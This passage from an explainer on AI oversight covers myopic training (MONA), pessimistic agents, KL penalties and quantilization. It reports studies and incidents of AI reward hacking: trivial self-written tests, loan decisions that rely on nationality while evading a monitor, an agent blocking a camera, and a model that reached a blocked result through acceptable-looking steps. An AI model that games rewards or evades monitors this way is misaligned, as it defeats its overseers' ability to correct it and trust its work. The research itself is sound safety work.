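The paper's main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that variable, to something the agent is trying to maximize. This means the agent could gain by influencing the variable.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation and, through it, every later one, and each situation affects a reward that counts towards the agent's total. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later situation and reward. Under MONA, only the current step's immediate reward and approval count for the current decision. Later situations don't affect either of them, so the agent has a control incentive only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward,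 and the approval.

Under MONA, the agent is still rewarded for the overseer's approval of each step, so it can gain by making an action look more useful than it is, for example with a misleading description. It can also exploit the overseer's blind spots for single actions as easily as before. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not address flattery or other single-step hacks. They argue that these are usually easier to detect and prevent, because a single step gives the agent fewer options and less chance to reach situations that people don't understand.

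The theorem also concerns incentives rather than behaviour. A myopic agent can take the first half of a hack because it looks good in itself, and then find the second half rewarding. More foresight doesn't always bring more reward. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, gave an example to the podcast host Daniel Filan. One path gives rewards of about 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets 91 in total. One that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Lindner said the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would give a strong guarantee.

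### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings built to make multi-step hacks likely. In the language model comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

The test-writing experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and another language model marked them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for a program was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

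Under ordinary training, the measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on high-quality tests that weren't used in training. After about 500 training steps, the model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

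Filan asked why MONA would avoid easy tests if they were as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the model marking the tests probably also scored comprehensive ones somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If both kinds of test had earned the same reward, MONA would not have favored either, and the result would have depended on how the model behaved before training. Lindner thinks it is fair to assume that a human overseer has a slight preference for good work. That seems reasonable for tests that repeat themselves ten times, but less so for a first step that looks entirely normal.

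In the loan experiment, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.4.

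Agents given ordinary training exceeded that score. Their decisions still depended on nationality, and changing only the nationality in otherwise identical applications changed the outcome. The monitor's penalties nevertheless stayed below 0.002 out of 1. Agents trained with MONA received equally low penalties, but they scored close to the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions. Each method had five runs.

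This result shows that a monitor can find almost nothing wrong with a first step that influences the second in a forbidden way, but not that the monitor's penalty taught the model to avoid detection. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the outcome was much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

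The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the reward is 1 for every box, minus 0.01 for each move. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. The experimenters based approval on the future reward that an agent with the intended behaviour could expect from each position. Blocking the camera brings such an agent no closer to its goal, so doing so earns no extra approval.

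Here the experimenters could also vary the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which later rewards can reinforce earlier ones. The agent pushed in one box as intended at a horizon of one, which is MONA, but blocked the camera at long horizons. When the experimenters added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job, but it still did so without blocking the camera over a range that Lindner recalled as roughly five to 15 steps. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one.

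To test whether myopic optimization had worked here merely because the agent never came across the hack, the experimenters started from an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA made it stop, so the method can remove a hack that the agent already knows. Lindner was surprised by how little the noise mattered, but pointed out that random noise is a fairly harmless kind of error. An overseer that consistently overrated the steps leading to a hack would be more dangerous, and an uncertainty estimator with blind spots would miss that kind of error.

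### When approval depends on outcomes

Myopic training can fail when approval for an action depends on what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of approval in the loan setting. They gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the rewriting. The decisions came to depend on nationality again, even though training was still myopic.

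With the fixed copy, the first step's reward again included the later reward. The agent therefore had the same reason to influence the copy that it previously had to cooperate with its own future self. A further test suggests that this happens easily. Early in ordinary training, a fixed copy earned nearly as much from the rewritten applications as the agent did, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. The agent's own decisions earned clearly more than the copy's only later in training.

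Approval can depend on outcomes in less obvious ways. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who sets approval by the price in a prediction market, where traders bet on how much reward the agent will get. Traders who noticed that a rewritten application gives away the nationality would bet on a high reward, since they profit from being right and not from reporting a problem. The overseer would then approve of the application without knowing why the price was high. A better forecast makes the overseer less safe here, because it includes the effects of a hack but leaves out the explanation.

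### An overseer that had to learn

The approval in the camera experiment came from an exact calculation, but a real overseer has to learn from examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, replaces the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One predicts the probability that an action belongs to a run with the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it belongs to a run with the hack. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities.

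| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm what the original runs produced but do not replicate them. The third row comes from Heath's own experiment, which trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath ran most settings only once.

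The absence of hacking in the third row is weak evidence of safety. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and longer training might produce either competence or hacking. The second classifier also has to be trained on examples of the hack, whereas MONA is attractive because the overseer does not need to know the hack in advance. Still, the low rate of intended behaviour points to a difficulty with myopic training. All of its foresight comes from the overseer's approval, so an overseer that cannot tell useful early steps from useless ones gives the agent little to learn from.

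### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticized myopic training in 2020, several years before MONA. He argued that an overseer who approves actions by imagining their results can be deceived about those results. In his example, an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book an AI is writing, imagines a finished book that people will enjoy, and approves, without realising that the book would be pro-AI propaganda. The AI earns a reward for the first step of a long manipulation, even though training is based on that step alone.

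Lindner conceded to Filan that a policy of this kind could be optimal under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, since each small step towards it would have to please the overseer more than the honest alternative. Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which each step does. An AI designs chemicals, including one that would make the overseer slightly woozy and more inclined to approve. The overseer foresees this approval, takes it as a good sign and approves now, so training favours a slightly stronger chemical each time. Lindner did not object to the logic, but said the outcome was leaking into the approval, which a designer has to prevent.

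Filan concluded that an overseer is safe if it either doesn't foresee the high reward or foresees it and understands how the agent would get it. The danger arises when the overseer can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. Lindner found it hard to think of stories in which a person imagining the consequences would be in that position. Filan suggested one, in which the agent hands the job to another program or a company that is good at reaching targets. In the server example, the agent might propose a tool that minimizes disk use. The engineer could correctly and confidently predict that disk use will fall without knowing which files the tool would delete.

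Ngo also questioned whether approval differs much from an ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and the action leads to situation s′, one can define a reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · (the highest M available in s′)

An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards behaves as if it maximized M at each step, so an overseer who could give perfect approval could also give a perfect reward. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, accepted this. He argued for myopic training because people make mistakes, and small mistakes in a reward can make catastrophic plans worthwhile, while small mistakes in approval probably can't. An overseer who saw an agent trying to seize power to collect more berries would disapprove, but a reward based on the number of berries would go up.

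Ngo replied that a mistake should be measured by the flaw in the overseer's judgement, not by the number of actions it affects. One flaw, such as a weakness for a certain kind of argument, can distort the approval of every step in a plan. This objection is strong when the overseer relies on its own estimate of how unfamiliar an action is. If it fails to recognise a whole type of action as unfamiliar, its errors over a run will not be independent, and a plan made up of such actions can pass every check.

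Shah and Ngo also disagreed about the drawbacks of myopic approval. When an agent sends an email, an overseer who gives ordinary rewards can wait for the reply before judging the email, but one who gives myopic approval has to judge it immediately. Shah suggested that the overseer could look at the whole run before approving each action. Ngo answered that this restores the incentive for multi-step manipulation, because an overseer whom the run has deceived will approve of every step that led to the deception. The loan experiment with the fixed copy later supported Ngo's answer, at least for simulated outcomes.

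Shah also answered that the overseer could be more capable than the agent, for instance a person with several AI assistants, and could then predict consequences well enough. Ngo doubted that such predictions could replace real outcomes in a task like Go, where the best play goes beyond what people know. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expected a large improvement, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend trying closer monitoring before MONA, since the risks are still limited and MONA reduces performance somewhat.

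Ngo argued that an agent trained myopically can still think many steps ahead, and Shah agreed. Farquhar and colleagues likewise write that a model may pursue a multi-step hack for reasons that did not come from reinforcement learning, such as a character it acquired earlier in training.

### How long should a step be?

MONA gives no protection within a step, so its value depends on where each step ends. Some tasks divide naturally into steps, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. Lindner gave the example of a research agent that works for an hour before the overseer judges its approach, instead of working for a day and submitting a result.

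A long step gives the agent more room to act without close review. If the engineer approves an entire night's maintenance at once, she can see the pause, the move and the wipe together, but they are mixed in with several hundred other commands. She will probably read a summary, which the agent may have written. Training can also reinforce any combination of the night's actions that leads to a summary she likes.

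With short steps, the engineer can examine each command properly, and training no longer rewards one command for what it allows the next to achieve. But she scores the pause, the move and the wipe separately. Myopic optimization means the agent isn't trained to seek out the combination for a later reward, but it can still arrive at it by accident, with her approval at every step.

A compromise is to let rewards reinforce actions a few steps back and to add the overseer's approval at the end of that stretch. In the camera experiment, this helped when approval was noisy, because a moderate horizon made up for the overseer's mistakes but was too short to cover the hack. But the experimenters knew how many moves the hack took. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that designers who don't know this guess cautiously.

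The length of a step also affects novelty detection. If a step is one command from a list of 100, every step is familiar, and if it is a sequence of three commands, nearly every step is new. A detector is useless in either case because it almost always gives the same answer. It may be better for training to reward short steps while a monitor reads long stretches of work. This keeps the benefit of myopic training only if the monitor's verdict is used to stop or review a run, because using it to reward earlier steps would make approval depend on outcomes again.

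### Monitoring whole runs

One developer has already moved from checking individual actions to checking whole runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model often kept trying at restrictions where earlier models had given up, and it did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, an automatic check blocked the model's actions, and the model then reached the same forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model.

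Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This avoids the difficulty with new combinations because the check depends on where a sequence is heading, not on whether anyone has seen it before. OpenAI also built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs.

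To test the changes, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It gives no rates, and the model did not always repeat the behaviour in the reruns. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

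The account is good evidence that checks on single actions can miss what a sequence achieves, but much weaker evidence about intent. When one action was blocked, the model wrote in its reasoning and told the user that it was working around the check, which indicates that it did so deliberately to finish the task. This does not show that the model wanted to escape oversight for any other purpose, or that training had rewarded it for doing so. Some of the other failures may have happened simply because the model lost track of its instructions, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs.

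The account also doesn't bear directly on uncertainty estimates. The check that failed was looking for something specific, and OpenAI does not describe an overseer that scored the model's steps by how unfamiliar they were or lowered scores when it was unsure. It is unknown whether an uncertainty estimator would have reported high uncertainty for any of those steps, or for the sequence as a whole.

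## Can pessimism be designed so that disguise does not pay?

Disguise works against an overseer that judges uncertainty by how an action looks, because the agent only has to find a version that looks familiar. An overseer could instead keep every explanation of past events that the data have not ruled out, and score a plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. A disguised action would then score well only if every remaining explanation predicted a good result. This is probably the strongest proposal for removing the reward for disguise, but it is still mostly theoretical.

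### Training inside the least favourable model

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a forum post, explains how to apply the idea to reinforcement learning. It relies on a world-model, which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. Training goes through four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real world, and the results join its training data.
2. A second model, the adversary, learns a world-model from these data. Its predictions may be only slightly worse than those of the best available model. Within that limit, training pushes it to predict low rewards for the agent.
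3. The agent practises inside the adversary's world-model, and training reinforces whatever earns the most reward there.
4. The agent returns to the real world, and the loop starts again.

The margin in the second step sets the degree of pessimism, since a wider margin admits less likely models. The designer can also penalize complex models, which keeps out far-fetched explanations.

Suppose the server agent has occasionally deleted files that the company needed, and the engineer noticed and penalized it every time. These records fit two explanations equally well: that the reward falls when needed files disappear, or that it falls when the engineer notices they have disappeared. The explanations differ only for deletions she would miss, such as one that looks like a log clean-up. The second may well be more likely, because it describes how she actually gives rewards, and an agent trained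 on it would learn that disguise works. But the adversary can choose the first, and the agent then practises in a world where a disguised deletion is penalized as heavily as an open one, so it gains nothing from disguise.

This also applies to disguises that nobody has thought of. The detectors in the image experiments failed on inputs unlike their training data, whereas this agent tries out new actions inside the adversary's model and receives the penalty there. But the world-model needs to receive the agent's actual commands, because a summary could leave out the details that distinguish cleaning up a log from deleting a backup.

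The post applies the same reasoning to a puzzle that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. A system guards a diamond, and people train a "reporter" to state whether the diamond is still there, using labels they assign after watching a video. Training might produce a reporter that states what the system has inferred about the diamond, or one that states what a person watching the video would believe. Both fit the labels, but the second would miss a theft that the video doesn't show. The pessimistic answer is to train many reporters that fit the labels and raise the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works as long as at least one of them states what the system has inferred.

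### Two explanations and a cutoff

In the server example, suppose one model has a weight of 0.9, meaning that the overseer considers it 90 percent likely to be correct, and values the disguised replication change at 9 hours. Another has a weight of 0.1, predicts that the change will break the backups, and values it at −20. A pessimist that keeps every model with a weight of at least 0.05 scores the change at −20, so it prefers clearing old logs, which both models value at 5. This result depends on the second model having enough weight to be kept.

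The table shows what happens as the second model, which is the correct one, becomes less plausible to the overseer.

| Weight of the correct model | Average value | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.1 | −20 |
| 0.06 | 7.3 | −20 |
| 0.04 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 9 |

An overseer that used the average would choose the replication change over clearing logs in every row. The pessimist avoids the replication change in the first two rows but chooses it in the last two, because the correct model has fallen below the cutoff and no longer affects the score. At a weight of 0.01, the pessimist's score is even more wrong than the average.

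A single mistake in the data can push the correct model below the cutoff. Suppose the two explanations of the engineer's penalties each start with a weight of 0.5, and the records then gain one harmful deletion that she missed and rewarded. If that reward had a probability of 1 percent under the model in which all harm lowers the reward, and 99 percent under the model in which only noticed harm does, the first model's weight drops to 0.01. So a disguise that succeeds once during data collection can remove the explanation that would have penalized later disguises. *Safety cases for Pessimism* assumes training data in which lying, its main example, has always brought a penalty, and describes such data as easy to provide. That seems right for lies that the designers stage themselves, but such data is harder to ensure once the agent's own work enters the records.

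### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove how an idealized agent of this kind would behave. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each with a weight, and updates the weights after every observation. It selects models in order of weight, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β that the designer chooses. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across these models.

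With β = 0.95, this rule gives the same scores as the table. It differs from a fixed cutoff when the weight is spread over many models. If 100 models each have a weight of 0.01, a cutoff of 0.05 keeps none, while β = 0.95 keeps 96. The rule therefore makes the agent more cautious when it is less certain which model is right.

A purely pessimistic agent would have little reason to try anything, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, each with a probability equal to its weight, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every option has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

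The proofs assume that the true environment is in the agent's set of models, that the mentor's true policy is in the agent's set of guesses, and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number. Under these assumptions, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor approaches zero. Neither result limits how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that some environments contain traps, which are mistakes an agent cannot recover from, and that these rule out the usual bounds on total losses.

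The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a program can recognize E within a set limit on time and memory. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the initial weight of the true environment. The proof uses a "disaster model" that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c is this model's weight relative to the true one. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can change their relative weight. If β is high enough, the disaster model stays in the set. Any policy that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

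The theorem is relevant to disguise because it does not require the designer to describe E or anyone to recognize E when it happens, so the agent has no detector to fool. The theorem can also cover plans whose early steps look ordinary. Michael Cohen points out in his 2020 blog post of the same title that "taking an action that will probably cause E later" is itself an event, although recognizing it may take more computation than recognizing E.

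The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.001. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A 99 percent guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to bring the weight of the true environment close to 1, β = 0.99999 is enough. Watching longer than that does not help, because c stays the same until E happens.

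Cohen expects that a much lower β would prevent the kind of gaming that worries him most. In his example, an agent considers two explanations of its reward, that it depends on the operators' satisfaction or that it depends on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed only the second might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also keeps the first would expect this to displease the operators, so it would give the plan a low score. For this to work, only these two fairly plausible explanations have to survive the cutoff. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and advise readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

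### When the true model is missing

Cohen and Hutter can assume that the true environment is in their set of models because the set may include every model a computer can run. A neural network covers a much smaller range of models, and the real world may lie outside it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that is actually better. Among all policies that can change their behaviour over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The paper extends this result to large sets of policies that do not change over time. Using a small set does not generally solve the problem either, because the conditions that guarantee a safe choice of imperfect reward do not guarantee a safe choice of imperfect model. But the paper derives a planning horizon within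 which a relaxed form of the safety condition holds, which further supports short horizons like those in the MONA experiments.

Pessimism may still work despite the theorem, which shows that an imperfect model misjudges some pair of policies, not that the agent will choose a harmful one. A pessimist also doesn't need a correct ranking, as long as each policy the agent might adopt has at least one model in the set that does not overrate it. If the replication change is worth −20, a model that wrongly puts it at −50 protects the company as well as a correct model would.

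Even so, the models in a set may share an error, as those in reward-model ensembles often do. If every model that fits the engineer's records predicts no harm from replication settings, the worst-case score is still good. Allowing the adversary a wider range of models helps only if at least one of them predicts the harm.

### Can a learned adversary find the worst case?

The theory assumes an exact minimum over the models in the set, but in practice the adversary is a neural network that searches for that minimum. If the search misses the model that would penalize a disguise, the agent learns that the disguise works.

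The adversary has an advantage over a fixed estimator, which keeps the same blind spots however often an agent uses them. When the agent finds a plan that earns a high reward in the adversary's world-model, the next update lowers the plan's predicted reward. The agent may find another disguise, and the adversary can respond again. But the adversary may also lower the reward in a way unrelated to the disguise, for instance by predicting that commands fail on Tuesdays. The agent would then keep using the same plan on other days.

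A different kind of adversary has shown a similar weakness. *PROWL* (2026) rewards an adversarial policy for taking actions whose results a world-model predicts badly, so that the model can learn from its errors. In the run with the weakest constraint keeping the adversary close to its original behaviour, it began swinging the camera, eventually about twice as fast as in the other runs. The world-model could in principle learn from the resulting errors, but doing so used up capacity needed for more useful situations. Stronger constraints prevented the problem. The comparison is loose because this adversary chose actions rather than a world-model, but it shows that an adversary can score well on its own objective without finding the errors that matter.

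Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, built a working version of the idea for language models. Their adversary is a reward model rather than a world-model. They train it on human preferences in the usual way and then adjust it to minimize

(reward of the best-of-n responses − reward of reference responses) + b · (error on the preference data)

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that the reward model currently rates highest. The second part keeps the reward model consistent with the human judgements, and a larger b makes the model less pessimistic. Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Best-of-n selection simplifies the task because the selected responses change along with the reward model and no policy needs retraining.

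On Reddit summaries, the win rate of best-of-n summaries against human-written ones rose from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no penalty for moving away from its starting point. The policy moved far from the data and still did about as well as established methods or better. On IMDB film reviews, where they could measure the true reward, it clearly beat the alternatives.

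These results suggest that a pessimistic reward can replace a limit on how far a policy moves, at least for short texts. They are weaker evidence about disguise, because the experiments did not test for it and a summary is a single action with few ways to hide harm. In theory, the method guarantees only that the language model will not do much worse than policies that the preference data cover. It does not guarantee that the model will recognize a good response unlike any in the data.

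### Caution and useful novelty

In a comment on Cohen's post, Rohin Shah doubted that one setting of β could rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. Cohen had conceded in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. According to Cohen and Hutter, earlier experiments had found that making agents always assume the worst was more harmful than helpful.

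Under the safety theorem, a disaster model exists for every event in the permitted class, including harmless ones such as the first use of a better compression tool. Until somebody has used the tool, no observation can count against the model in which using it ends all reward. The rule also blocks events according to how simply a program can describe them, not how harmful they are, so a low β may prevent a useful innovation that is simple to describe and allow a disaster that takes a longer program to describe.

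The mentor is part of the answer, because once the engineer has used the new tool and received a normal reward, that result refutes the model that predicted disaster, and the agent can use the tool too. The agent can also outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to use patterns that are 99 percent certain given the evidence, and they suspect that people often overlook such patterns.

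*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests limiting caution to certain questions. With examples of truths and lies, a designer could make the agent pessimistic about whether it is lying but neutral about everything else. The agent would then not refuse to act because God might hate people who take ferries on Tuesdays, the post's example of a possibility that should not stop anyone from acting. This would remove much of the unnecessary caution, but it protects only against harms that somebody has thought to include, so it loses part of the general theorem's appeal.

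The post adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is true of the agent itself, but its developer would probably give it more freedom until it became useful. In the two-model example, the score jumps from −20 to 9 at the cutoff without any warning.

### The cost of computation

Cohen and Hutter's agent could not run on any real computer, because their algorithm considers every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If each step allows ten actions, ten observations and two rewards, there are about 10¹⁰⁵⁶ histories, and the algorithm must evaluate each one under every model in the set.

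They reply that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs many models by how well they fit the data, will make pessimism practical as well. Cohen's post already suggested an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. He also warned that approximations might lose the safety results, and the theorem gives no guarantee for an adversary that only approximates the worst case.

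### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models often use a form of caution that takes less computation. They train a model to imitate people, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty on the new policy's KL divergence from the imitator. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used such a penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out.

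A formula in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows what the penalty does. For two outputs x and y, the best policy under the penalty satisfies

p(x)/p(y) = [q(x)/q(y)] · exp((r(x) − r(y))/λ)

where q is the imitator's probability, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the imitator considers x and y equally likely, only the reward decides between them. With λ = 1, an output that the reward model wrongly rates 4 points higher becomes about 55 times as likely as the other. The penalty thus protects only to the extent that the imitator knows which actions a person would avoid, and in an unfamiliar situation it may not know.

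Cohen, Bengio and colleagues develop this into a theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They consider an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the person's actions, with shorter programs getting more weight. For each program that describes the person, there is another that behaves identically until some event E and then pursues reward by any means. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. This ratio stays the same until E happens, because both programs make the same predictions up to that point.

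Once E happens, an agent can follow the second program from then on with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits. The total does not keep growing, because after a few strange actions the imitator predicts more of them. More training data helps very little. There is always some event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

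As in the proof for the pessimistic agent, a program that departs from experience only after E keeps its weight because no data can count against it. This gives the pessimistic agent a reason to avoid E, but it lets an agent that only has to stay close to the imitator behave in extreme ways after E and still meet that requirement.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) over 256 tokens of conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of the allowed divergence early on to write empty lines, after which writing more of them added almost no divergence. The student's replies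 then became empty too and scored a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, this happened less consistently.

Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7 percent of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was close to the imitator but far from the people the imitator copied. Longer conversations did not make silence rarer, so a small divergence per token can hide a large change in behaviour.

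The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget to switch to a simple, unlikely habit. It does not confirm the theory's further claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. Silence was simple for other reasons, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that neither Mixtral nor the training was strong enough to produce the failure the theorem describes. The reward was also a crude measure of sentiment, which is easy to exploit.

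They propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 to the engineer clearing logs and 0.1 to her deleting a backup, while another gives a probability of 1 to her clearing logs. The pessimistic imitator then clears logs with a probability of 0.9, never deletes the backup, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. Any finite limit on the agent's KL divergence from this imitator rules out deleting the backup. As long as the true model of the engineer is among the plausible ones, the agent is at least as close to her as it is to the imitator.

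Requests for help become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but the agent can still make many of them. If the probability of asking fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator because nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. An ensemble is the obvious substitute, but they hesitate to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every plausible account of what the person being imitated would do.

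## What can an overseer do in practice, and what does it cost?

Nobody can yet run the pessimistic agents described in the theory, so developers have to work with overseers that have blind spots. They can make the blind spots harder to reach, find some of them early, or keep an agent from benefiting by staying in them. Each of these measures reduces performance, takes people's time, or does both.

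### Limiting the search

Overseers most often limit an agent by penalizing its distance from an imitator or other reference policy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the agent near the region where the reward model was trained. But the penalty still allows behaviour that no person would choose, as the silent teacher example showed.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue more generally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that such a penalty cannot guarantee fewer bad actions without also reducing the good ones, because it depends only on the policy and the scores the policy receives.

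Developers sometimes reset the reference policy to the current policy during training. In theory, training in k such stages ends at the same policy as training once with a penalty k times weaker. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* reports that the learned reward roughly matched this prediction, but that true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the path training takes as well as on how far the policy moves.

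Early stopping limits how long the search goes on. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's total reward rises as its point moves in that direction.

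Suppose the overseer's reward and the true reward point in directions 30 degrees apart. Inside the solid, training moves the point straight along the overseer's direction, and both rewards rise. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, so its path turns away from the overseer's direction, and later faces turn it further. The rule stops training once the path has turned by more than 60 degrees, because it may then be more than 90 degrees from the true direction, and the true reward may be falling.

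A designer does not know the true direction, so they have to assume an upper limit on the angle. With a limit of 80 degrees, training must stop as soon as the path has turned by 10 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that using the rule can lose a lot of reward and that the quantities it needs take a lot of computation.

John Wentworth objected in a comment that the proxies that cause problems usually don't stay close to the true goal everywhere. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the payments no longer had anything to do with reducing the number of snakes. A co-author of the paper replied that its angle gives equal weight to all situations and actions, including rare ones, so two rewards that agree on everyday behaviour may still be far apart by this measure. That answers the objection in theory, but the engineer would need a limit on her errors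 over all actions, including those in her blind spots, and she has no obvious way to get one.

Quantilization limits how selective the search is. The designer takes candidates from a trusted source, such as the engineer's own way of working, and ranks them by score. The agent then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. No action can become more than 1/q times as common as it was in the trusted source, so if harm is never negative,

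expected harm ≤ (1/q) · expected harm from the trusted source

This holds however badly the overseer misjudges an action. With q = 0.1, a blind spot that makes up one in 1,000 of the trusted proposals gets chosen at most 1 percent of the time. A search for the best of 5,000 proposals would come across it 99 percent of the time.

Choosing at random from the top tenth of candidates means the agent usually gives up its best ideas. Suppose the candidates' values follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 2, and the overseer scores them correctly. A random choice from the top tenth is worth about 8.5 hours on average, compared with about 12.4 for the best of 5,000 candidates.

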